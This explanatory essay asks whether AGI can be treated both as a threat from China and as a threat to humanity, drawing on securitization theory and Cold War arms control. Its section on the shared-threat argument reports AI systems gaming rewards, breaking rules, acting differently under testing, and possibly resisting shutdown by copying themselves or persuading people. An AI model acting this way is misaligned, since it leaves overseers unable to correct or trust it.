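# Can AGI be treated as both a threat from China and a threat to humanity?

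## What are the two framings, and what would it mean for them to coexist?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could do most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and in September 2026 the White House said that China had agreed to the label, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Expected timelines have shortened quickly since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. A few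 think it is already here.

The United States and China lead the development of AGI, and people who work on security describe it in two ways. The rivalry framing treats AGI as a contest between states, in which the main danger is that the other side wins. The shared-threat framing treats AGI as a danger to all people, whichever country builds it. Many governments, companies and strategists now use both. A policy, text or argument that relies on both at once is a combined position. Whether such positions are consistent matters in practice, because the two framings can call for opposite actions.

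### The rivalry argument

Set out in steps, the case for treating AGI as a race with China runs roughly like this:

1. AGI may arrive soon.
2. It may arrive suddenly, because AI that can do AI research speeds up the making of better AI. A lead of a few months could then grow into a very large one.
3. The first country to get there can turn its lead into lasting dominance.
4. China is trying to get there, and would use that dominance against the United States and its allies.
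5. So the United States must get there first, and should slow China down in the meantime.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, steps 1 to 3 became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, under the names "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage". The military worry behind step 3 is mostly about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe analysts who fear that a very advanced AI could locate and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would leave the enemy without a nuclear deterrent.

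The conclusion has official backing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump has expressed a similar view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Treating AGI as a threat from China leads to a policy of building fast, regulating lightly and holding China back. The main tool for holding China back is export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. The Trump administration strictly controls sales of the most advanced AI chips to China but has made an exception for Nvidia's H200, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美财长大放厥词* (2026). The Commerce Department decides on such sales.

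Critics mostly attack steps 3 and 4. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead before its owner can use it. Rendall and colleagues, who report both objections, also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least so far. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo objects to the whole zero-sum picture and warns that it raises the risk of a conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

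The argument also holds only if the winner can control what it has built, a premise that usually goes unstated. A country that reaches superintelligence first but cannot direct it has not gained dominance over anyone.

### The shared-threat argument

That missing premise is where the other argument starts.

1. Developers may build AI far more capable than people, perhaps soon.
2. They cannot yet reliably give such a system the goals they intend, or check which goals it has.
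3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, and harder to reach after a shutdown. A system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist correction.
4. People could not outwit or overpower a system that far ahead of them.
5. None of this depends on which country the developers work in.
6. So every country has an interest in nobody building such a system before its makers can control it.

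The danger in this argument is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. This could happen even if the system were neither malicious nor conscious. Rendall and colleagues stress that the main worry is harm as a by-product, for instance because the system uses up resources that people need. They are also unconvinced by the common reply that someone could switch the system off, because a superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on.

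Step 2 has the most direct evidence. Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward, and some have knowingly broken rules to do so. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so that behaviour is weak evidence of what a system will do elsewhere. Tests have become less informative too, because leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

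The later steps rest much more on reasoning than on observation, because nobody has a superintelligent system to examine. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power against its makers' wishes poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. That is a weaker claim than "AI will kill us", but it is enough to make the argument worth considering, since people take serious precautions against disasters with much less than a 50% chance of happening.

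Loss of control is one danger that crosses borders. Analysts who spoke to ABC News added another, terrorist attacks carried out with the help of AI, which could hit either country.

| | Rivalry framing | Shared-threat framing |
|---|---|---|
| What is in danger | The United States and its allies | Humanity |
| Where the danger comes from | China getting to AGI first | An AI system that nobody controls, whoever built it |
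| Remedy | Faster US development, light regulation, export controls | Slower or conditional development, testing, limits that bind every builder |
| What counts as failure | Coming second | Anyone building it too soon |

Despite the differences in the table, both arguments assume that very powerful AI will arrive soon. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, because of procurement, production and the difficulty of changing organisations, has less reason to accept either. Believing in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI in a rapid cycle, gives a person reason to worry more about both China and loss of control. This probably explains much of why the same people so often make both arguments.

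The two framings conflict in their remedies. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and everyone may lose control of the technology. They argue that racing increases the danger of losing control because it pushes competitors to cut corners on safety. On their account, a country that races to beat its rival adds to the threat to humanity.

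### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Both framings fit what international relations scholars call securitization, in which a speaker presents something as a threat to survival and an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists its parts as the speaker, the threat, the audience, the exceptional measures, and the referent object, which is the thing said to be in danger. In the rivalry framing, the referent object is a nation, or sometimes the "free world". In the shared-threat framing it is humanity, and scholars call securitization on that scale macrosecuritization.

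Securitization succeeds or fails depending on whether the audience finds the speaker persuasive, not on whether the threat is real. A whole government may therefore be persuaded of an imaginary threat.

The two framings differ as much in their exceptional measures as in their referent objects. Treating AGI as a threat from China could justify a Manhattan Project to build it, while treating it as a threat to humanity could justify a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI model above some level of capability. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such a system would probably need securitization first. Ordinary reporting rules would not, since drug makers and airlines already follow similar rules.

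Their study also suggests how the framings were distributed in American debate before 2025. They coded 25 US texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and the press. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Passages about militarization made up 10.67% of the coded material in that report, and passages about regulation made up 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%. Humanity appeared as the referent object mostly in statements by scientists. One statement, from the Center for AI Safety in 2023, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sample is small and the researchers chose the texts, so the figures illustrate a contrast between institutions but cannot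 measure American opinion.

Critics of the rivalry framing think that presenting AI as a national security contest affects both the policy debate and the contest itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. People who propose safety testing then have to rebut the charge that it helps China, whatever the proposal's merits. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues further that writing like Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which urged the United States to stay ahead of China, helps create the dangerous contest it claims only to describe. That may well be right, but the contest might exist anyway.

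### Three meanings of "coexist"

The two framings can coexist logically, politically or practically. People who argue about the subject often slide from one meaning to another.

The two framings coexist logically if both can be true, and as claims about risk they can. China might use AGI to dominate other countries, and AGI might also escape the control of whoever builds it. The framings conflict only if loss of control is certain, because then there would be nothing to win, or impossible, because then only the contest with China would remain. Someone who thinks loss of control is possible but not certain can reasonably fear both.

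Some critics still see a contradiction. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* finds one in Henry Kissinger's last book, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. The book presents AI as a future "key determinant of order in the world" and as a force that, if unmanaged, endangers its creators. But the condition "if unmanaged" makes these claims compatible, because a technology can be a great prize for those who manage it and a disaster for those who don't, as explosives are.

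Political coexistence means that one coalition, speech or law can include both framings. This is harder, because the people who care most about China and the people who care most about extinction may not want to sign the same text. It is also easy to overstate, because a country can have both framings in circulation without anyone combining them, as when generals talk about China and scientists talk about humanity. In the texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied, both framings appeared in the national debate, but largely in documents from different institutions.

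Practical coexistence is the most demanding kind because both framings have to change what people do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that concern for the nation and concern for humanity can work together, but find that emphasizing national security often conflicts with what global security requires. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly told ABC News that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to take aggressive action together because both have declared AI valuable for global competition.

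The two framings no longer coexist in practice when a combined position collapses, meaning that its holders still use the language of a shared threat but only the rivalry framing affects what they do. An argument Trump made on 13 September 2026 comes close to this from the start. He said that winning the race with China would help to address the risks of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). If winning is the whole remedy for both threats, the danger to humanity never gives anyone a reason to do anything they wouldn't already do to beat China, though he may be right that a leader has more room for caution.

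### How to tell whether a position has collapsed

Nobody can observe a government's sincerity, so the evidence has to come from texts and conduct. In a law or an agreement, the clauses that carry money, deadlines or penalties are a good place to look. Suppose a bill sets fines for selling chips to China but only "encourages" companies to study loss of control. It mentions both threats, but it will change behaviour only on chip sales.

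Legislators and negotiators cut provisions before a bill or agreement is final, and those cuts are better evidence of their priorities than the original draft. If they regularly cut the safety provisions and keep the China provisions, they have shown that they put the threat from China first, whatever the preamble still says. A single deletion proves little, since a clause can be cut because it was badly drafted.

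The hardest test of whether the two framings can coexist is whether anyone will give up some of their lead for the sake of caution, by delaying a model, accepting inspection, or sharing a safety method that a rival could use. Many other measures can't serve as a test because they suit both framings. For example, a government might make AI companies guard their models against theft to keep them from China, from terrorists, or from both. The precautionary slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in September 2026 is at least the right kind of case, because he warned in the same text that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

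These signs can also mislead in the other direction. Members of a new dialogue may begin with steps that require little sacrifice because they distrust each other, and accept more demanding restraints later. The absence of such restraints in the first months is weak evidence of collapse, but it would be much stronger evidence after several years or a serious accident.

### One official, two statements

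Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, is a useful example because he describes himself as one of the point people on American AI policy and the point person on economic relations with China. In September 2026 he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, his warning leaves no room for treating AGI as a threat to humanity as well.

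On 10 November he spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, he described a new dialogue with China on "superintelligence" to guard against shared risks. The two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents. He spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" and also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

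Bessent may have changed his mind in those two months, or adjusted his tone for a different audience. His earlier remarks suggest a third reading, in which the statements are consistent because America's lead makes cooperation possible. In May, he doubted that there would be any talks on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June, according to Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of the technology, above safety or job losses, and said that China was willing to talk because America was ahead.

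This position is coherent, and it could combine the two framings. But countries in a race give up little by exchanging test methods and incident alerts, and nothing in the Reuters account of the speech indicates that either country would hold back a model. If an alert came through the new channel and the safe response was for American companies to stop for six months, with no guarantee that Chinese companies would do the same, Bessent's September and November statements would support different decisions.

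## How does security theory fit a global threat and a national threat together?

A government that fears both China and uncontrolled AI has to rank the two fears when they call for different actions. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), Barry Buzan and Ole Waever, who helped develop securitization theory, proposed an explanation of how such rankings form. Until then, the theory had mostly dealt with the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups become friends or enemies. It is easier for one state to present another as a threat than for a speaker to convince people that all humanity is in danger.

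If that is right, treating AGI as a threat from China has an initial advantage over treating it as a threat to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest this is because a nation faces a clearly defined opponent, which strengthens its members' sense of belonging. Humanity has no such opponent, unless people come to see AI itself as one.

### What makes a threat "macro"

According to Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a 2024 study of China's place in global security debates, the referent object of a macrosecuritization (what is said to be threatened) must be larger than a nation or a region. It could be a civilization or the international order, and need not be all of humanity. The threat may be narrow or reach into almost every area of policy. The more widely audiences accept the claim, the more successful the macrosecuritization is.

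Buzan and Waever proposed four cases: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. They also distinguished four kinds of universal claim, which the right-hand column below applies to AI.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker says | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Our ideology would improve life for everyone | American leadership in AI will keep the world free |
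| Exclusive | Our group has superior rights | Our nation deserves to rule, and AI will let it |
| Existing order | Something endangers institutions that all states rely on | AI gives terrorists powers that only states should have |
| Physical threat | Something endangers humanity or the planet | Nobody can control a superintelligence |

A threat can be large without being shared. The Cold War was about as large as a securitization can get, yet each side treated the other as the threat. The term "macrosecuritization" therefore covers fears for the free world as well as fears for humanity, although only fears for humanity give Washington and Beijing a threat in common.

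Linked securitizations form a security constellation. Within it, a large threat can take priority over smaller ones, as the Cold War did over many regional concerns. It can also absorb them, so that a local conflict becomes one front in a global struggle against "communism" or "terrorism", or link them without ranking them.

China's policy in Xinjiang is an example of absorption. The Chinese government had long presented unrest there as counter-revolution and separatism. In September 2001 it adopted the language of the war on terror and began calling the unrest terrorism. Vuori thinks this may have been opportunistic at first. The local campaign was not restrained by the global label, and the government later expanded it to include internment camps.

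Large threats can also stop shaping how people see smaller ones. China and the Soviet Union fell out although both were communist. In Indonesia, anti-communism fitted local ideas about "bad elements" during the Cold War, but the war on terror never took hold there in the same way. Climate change is perhaps the closest warning for AI, because speakers have described it in increasingly apocalyptic terms while proposing measures that mostly stay within ordinary politics.

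### Two ways to nest AI

In this theory either threat can contain the other.

If governments treated loss of control over AI as the overriding threat, the United States and China would still spy on each other and argue about Taiwan, but the shared threat would limit what they did with AI. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this with the way the Cold War often limited the regional rivalries beneath it. Greece and Turkey, for instance, both stayed in the NATO alliance despite repeated crises between them. The essay concedes that the comparison is limited, because a common enemy state held each bloc together. An AI threat would have to restrain the two leading powers themselves, and it would come from a technology that both of them want.

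If governments rank the rivalry with China above the threat to humanity, the risk of losing control of AGI becomes another reason to beat China, either because Chinese developers might be more careless or because only a country with a long lead has time to be careful. Protecting humanity is still a goal, but an American victory becomes the way to achieve it.

Either arrangement could produce the same export controls, but Washington would treat them differently. If loss of control comes first, Washington can bargain with the controls and might relax them in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. Relaxing them is a loss whatever China offers if the rivalry comes first, and each new worry about AI safety is another reason to tighten them.

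A government can also handle the two threats separately, with some officials working on chips and others on testing. Nobody has to rank the threats until a decision requires it. Many positions that combine them probably take this form.

Vuori points out that most states have written national security into law, with emergency powers attached, while declaring a global emergency usually gives officials no new powers. A minister who calls AI a national threat can use existing agencies, budgets and secrecy rules, while one who calls it a threat to humanity mostly has to persuade other governments. People who speak for humanity also tend to present themselves as having no national interest, which a rival has good reason to doubt.

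### Why threats to humanity often lose

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, wrote his dissertation on why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for human survival. A memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces its abstract. In outline, he argued that:

1. No world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the great powers together decide whether a threat to humanity gets a serious response.
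2. Two accounts of the danger compete for their attention. One presents it as a threat to humanity, the other as a matter of national survival.
3. Three things influence which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much influence the domestic groups on each side have over the government, and what political leaders believe about the threats.
4. If the national account prevails, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and the great powers put their own security first.

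Under his definition, which *Against Aschenbrenner* quotes, failure occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive through extraordinary action, but states respond too weakly to reduce or neutralise the danger.

The essay lists ten cases from the dissertation and describes four of them as successes or partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The other six are the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and AI. Sears studied three cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. According to Lecavalier (2023), he defended the dissertation in October 2022. That was a month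 before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his AI case ends before most of the political argument about AGI began.

### How strong is the evidence?

Four of the ten cases were partial successes, which supports "often fails" better than "nearly always fails". Counting ten cases is also generous, because four are about nuclear weapons and two are about the climate. The list therefore covers six distinct problems, and mostly the same great powers made the decisions each time.

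The definition also affects the result. The list includes a danger only if someone credible has called it a threat to humanity, so it leaves out problems that governments solved before anyone described them that way. Whether a response was "sufficient" is a matter of judgement. A stricter researcher could call both the non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention failures. The treaty kept the number of nuclear states small but left thousands of warheads in place, and the Soviet Union secretly kept making biological weapons after the convention banned them.

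A more serious problem is that the technologies differed in how much advantage they offered. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer could not win anyone a war, and many officers doubted that biological weapons were much use, but atomic bombs were plainly useful. Perhaps leaders talk about national survival when a technology offers a large advantage, and refuse limits on it for the same reason. Describing the threat as national would then be a result of that advantage, and changing the description would do little. If this is the better explanation, limits on AI will be hard to achieve, because few technologies have offered a larger advantage.

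Biological weapons raise a different difficulty for Sears. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states gave up their programmes because of national security calculations and only later negotiated the convention. In their account, the United States stopped its programme to make adversaries less likely to get such weapons. National self-interest thus led to an agreement that protected everyone. They conclude that national securitization can be a step towards macrosecuritization, and that the choice of protective measures matters more than the choice of referent object.

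Other scholars explain the nuclear failures without giving rivalry the central role. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, blame the system of sovereign states. They argue that a serious attempt to protect humanity challenges that system, and that policymakers working inside it come to treat the danger as something people can live with indefinitely. Their evidence comes from the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that states find nuclear deterrence hard to give up because its routine gives them a stable sense of identity. Both explanations fit the atomic bomb about as well as Sears's does, and with so few cases it's hard to choose among them.

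### The argument over *Situational Awareness*

*Against Aschenbrenner* used Sears's theory to criticise *Situational Awareness*, whose author is a former OpenAI employee and the founder of an AI investment firm. It counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China.

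Word counts are a crude measure, and Aschenbrenner did address loss of control. He wanted the United States to be one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months, so that it could spend perhaps six extra months on making superintelligence safe. This position combines the two threats by making the race with China a way to gain time for dealing with the shared one.

The critic's best argument is that the country might never use that time. To get the lead, the government would have to persuade itself that AI supremacy is a matter of survival. It would then have to abandon that belief, just when victory seemed close, to use the lead for caution. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and during the "missile gap" scare American officials feared they were behind in a race they were winning. These examples don't prove that a country can never use a lead for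 caution, but anyone who proposes the plan should be able to say who would order the pause and why the security agencies would obey.

In the comments below the essay, Stephen Clare objected that the critic had treated the matter as a choice between stories and had neglected incentives. Aschenbrenner had rejected treaties because a country months behind in AGI might stay behind permanently, so each side would be tempted to break out of any agreement. The critic admitted he had missed that passage, but replied that states which mainly want security, rather than dominance, might still keep to a deal. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner believed, a country about to build it would be inviting a pre-emptive attack, and both sides might prefer that nobody built it. An agreement might also be easier to reach than in 1946, when the United States already had the bomb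 and the Soviet Union would not give up building one.

Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation. But he wanted an argument that national securitization is more dangerous than the alternative, which the critic did not supply. Attempting cooperation has its own risks, including the spread of dangerous technology and lasting authoritarian rule. Another commenter pointed to a disagreement about how long it would take to learn to control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought researchers could do it within months, given a lead, but a one-year lead is of little use to someone who expects the work to take decades.

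Sears's cases cannot show whether stories or incentives matter more, because in most of them both favored the same outcome. But the critique shows that *Situational Awareness* treats one possible ranking of the threats as the only one.

### Threat language and risk language

Whether a text is about the nation or about humanity is only part of what matters. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, in their study of 25 American texts, also separated threat language from risk language. A text in threat language describes direct harm, usually from an identifiable enemy, and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. A text in risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins and monitoring. Either language can go with either referent object:

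| | Threat language | Risk language |
|---|---|---|
| The nation or the free world | The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI; *Situational Awareness* | President Biden's 2023 executive order |
| Humanity | The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction | Statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings |

The researchers also counted how often pairs of themes occurred together. "Catastrophic" occurred with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". "Adversary" occurred with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. In these texts, the global and national threats look more like two separate threats than one inside the other, though most of the texts date from 2019 to 2024.

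The party in power, as well as the institution, may explain the contrast between the security commission and the Biden White House. Most of the threat-based government documents came from the first Trump administration, though the researchers call that evidence inconclusive.

The researchers prefer risk language because it allows governments to regulate AI without declaring a permanent emergency and leaves more room for agreement with rivals. This is plausible, since a Chinese official can more easily sign a document about managing risks than one that names China as the threat. But risk language may be too mild for the strongest version of the shared-threat framing. If a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone, safety margins and routine monitoring are a strange response, and a ban on building it would be an exceptional measure. The researchers accept that treating risk as routine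 can also make insecurity feel permanent.

### When commercial AI becomes a security matter

Most advanced AI comes from companies that sell it to the public, so someone has to turn a commercial product into a security issue before either framing can lead to exceptional measures. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, distinguishes "low AGI", meaning commercial systems under ordinary regulation, from "high AGI", meaning state systems for defence and intelligence. He gives three conditions under which officials can move AI from the first category into the second:

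- **Capability.** The closer AI comes to offering a decisive military advantage, the more believable the security argument becomes.
- **Access.** When a government classifies AI work, fewer outsiders know enough to contradict its claims about the danger.
- **Rivalry.** An audience that already fears China will more readily accept that a particular chip or model is dangerous.

His example of a successful move is the American controls of October 2022 on chip sales to China. Before then, the United States had mostly treated chips as an ordinary export licensing matter.

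Max draws on the psychological idea that people think concretely about things they deal with every day and abstractly about distant things. An engineer who works with a commercial model sees its particular faults, while an official who imagines a secret Chinese programme has only a general picture of an enemy. Max therefore expects commercial developers to resist the language of existential threat. This doesn't fit AI very well, because many people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction build AI systems for a living.

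He predicts "fragmented coexistence", in which countries cooperate on standards and safety research for commercial systems and compete without limits in military ones. His main precedent is the European Union and Russia, which kept trading energy for years after their political relations broke down over Ukraine in 2014. He presents this as a stable balance, but the European Union drastically cut its purchases of Russian energy after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The precedent shows that cooperation can survive alongside a rivalry for several years, but that a crisis can end most of it quickly.

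### What the theory leaves open

Sears's three conditions point mostly towards rivalry between the United States and China. The distribution of power between the two countries is unsettled, and AI may unsettle it further. Security agencies are also influential in both governments. But *Against Aschenbrenner* notes that expert communities influenced governments on the ozone hole and nuclear winter. It also notes that AI companies have publicly admitted that their products might endanger humanity, which makes the danger harder for them to deny later.

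Leaders' beliefs are the condition that could change fastest. A serious accident might quickly convince the US and Chinese presidents of a danger that scientists had failed to get across for years. But we can't tell from the theory how bad the accident would have to be, or whether leaders would blame the technology or each other. For example, if a Chinese AI system escaped control, it could strengthen the case in Washington for treating AGI as a threat from China or as a threat to humanity.

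Timing may matter as much as persuasion. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on Sears, argues that there was no consensus about the nuclear threat when scientists invented the bomb. Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the weapon and could not easily give it up. A forum summary of the article, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, suggests that AI could become locked in the same way. It borrows an image from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Because one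 more rung can always look like a reasonable gamble, a government might sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity and still never put that threat ahead of the one from China.

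## What does the Cold War show about cooperating with an enemy?

American and Soviet leaders spent four decades preparing to fight each other with weapons that could have destroyed both countries. They faced a rival and a shared danger at once, and made several agreements while the rivalry went on. Two doctrines explained how enemies could cooperate. Arms control treats cooperation as one way a country protects itself from its enemy. Common security holds that nuclear-armed adversaries can be safe only together.

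### Two doctrines

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the case for arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) quotes their three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. In outline, the argument is:

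1. Two enemies want to defeat each other, but both also want to avoid certain outcomes, such as a war that starts with a false alarm.
2. Neither can rule out such a war alone, because it also depends on what the other side does.
3. Each therefore gains if the other has less reason to panic or to strike first.
4. A general who wants to protect his own country should want such measures for the same reason that he wants missiles.

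The United States could be safer if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy, because a Soviet commander who knew they would survive an attack would not need to fire them at the first warning. So arms control might mean more of some weapons. *The Future of Arms Control* likewise calls arms control an extension of traditional strategy and doubts that it must reduce armaments. Schelling and Halperin did not ask either side to trust the other or to stop competing. Still, they admitted that "military collaboration with potential enemies is not a concept that comes naturally."

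The idea of common security came from a commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, with members from NATO, Warsaw Pact and neutral countries. The commission adopted its report on 25 April 1982, according to *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a book from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Palme presented the reasoning to the United Nations that June in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme* (1982). He argued that no number of weapons can protect a country from nuclear attack, so military superiority cannot make it safe, and opponents "can survive only together."

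The commission therefore recommended that countries aim for parity (roughly equal forces) rather than superiority. It also said they should abandon "linkage", the practice of making arms talks conditional on an adversary's good behaviour elsewhere. Eventually, it argued, common security should replace deterrence.

Schelling and Halperin wanted to make deterrence more stable, and suggested no final goal beyond avoiding catastrophe. A hawk, meaning a policymaker who prioritizes strength against a rival and distrusts agreements with it, can accept their doctrine and still treat beating the enemy as the top priority. Palme's doctrine of common security requires governments to put the shared danger first. It is less clear what a government should do if it accepts common security and its rival doesn't.

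### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at cooperation came before either doctrine existed. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier and diplomat, presented the United Nations with a plan for an international body to control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would give up its bombs in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first.

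The order mattered because each version left one side exposed. The American version required the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet version required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that the Soviet position shifted somewhat. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose all checking. Molotov, the foreign minister, then proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin approved. But at the end of December ten countries voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The US Department of Energy considers the plan dead by early 1947.

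Both countries had kept working on atomic weapons throughout the talks. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were still going on.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they warn against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. That is good advice, but a fairer plan might have failed too. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The episode is probably Sears's best example of national fear outweighing fear for humanity.

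### Agreements during the rivalry

Later negotiators tried for much less and got more of it. The table leaves out the rivalry around each agreement, which was often intense.

| Agreement | Main terms | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct text link between Washington and Moscow | Nothing to check | Still exists |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Detection from outside the other country | Still in force |
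| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Countries without nuclear weapons do not acquire them; those with them negotiate towards disarmament | International inspectors in countries without nuclear weapons | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | SALT II was to replace it, but the US Senate never approved that treaty |
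| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | At most two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No development, production or stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories | The United States left in 2019 |

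The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Neither side had to give up any weapons. The two governments used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, in which they backed opposite sides. This kind of cooperation requires the least from each side, and the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China discussed in 2026 would be another example.

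The nuclear test ban removed most of the harm that testing did to other countries, while the United States and the Soviet Union continued to compete. Radioactive fallout was reaching people everywhere, whoever had set off the bomb. Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted to ban all tests, but underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismometer, and the two leaders could not agree on how many inspections to allow. So they banned the tests they could detect without inspections and permitted underground ones. Kennedy also promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests in return for their support, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

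The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly restricted other countries, at a time when the United States was fighting a North Vietnamese army that had Soviet weapons. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

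In May 1972 President Nixon had the harbour of Haiphong in North Vietnam mined while Soviet ships were there. Less than three weeks later he signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty in Moscow. The ABM Treaty closely followed Thomas Schelling's reasoning that both countries would be safer if neither could defend itself well against missiles. A country that could stop incoming missiles might dare to strike first, and its enemy would build more missiles to get through.

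The SALT freeze shows how verification can distort an agreement. Verification means checking, by technical or human means, whether a party keeps an agreement instead of taking its word. Satellites could count missile silos but could not detect how many warheads each missile carried, so the negotiators limited launchers. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and their stocks of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

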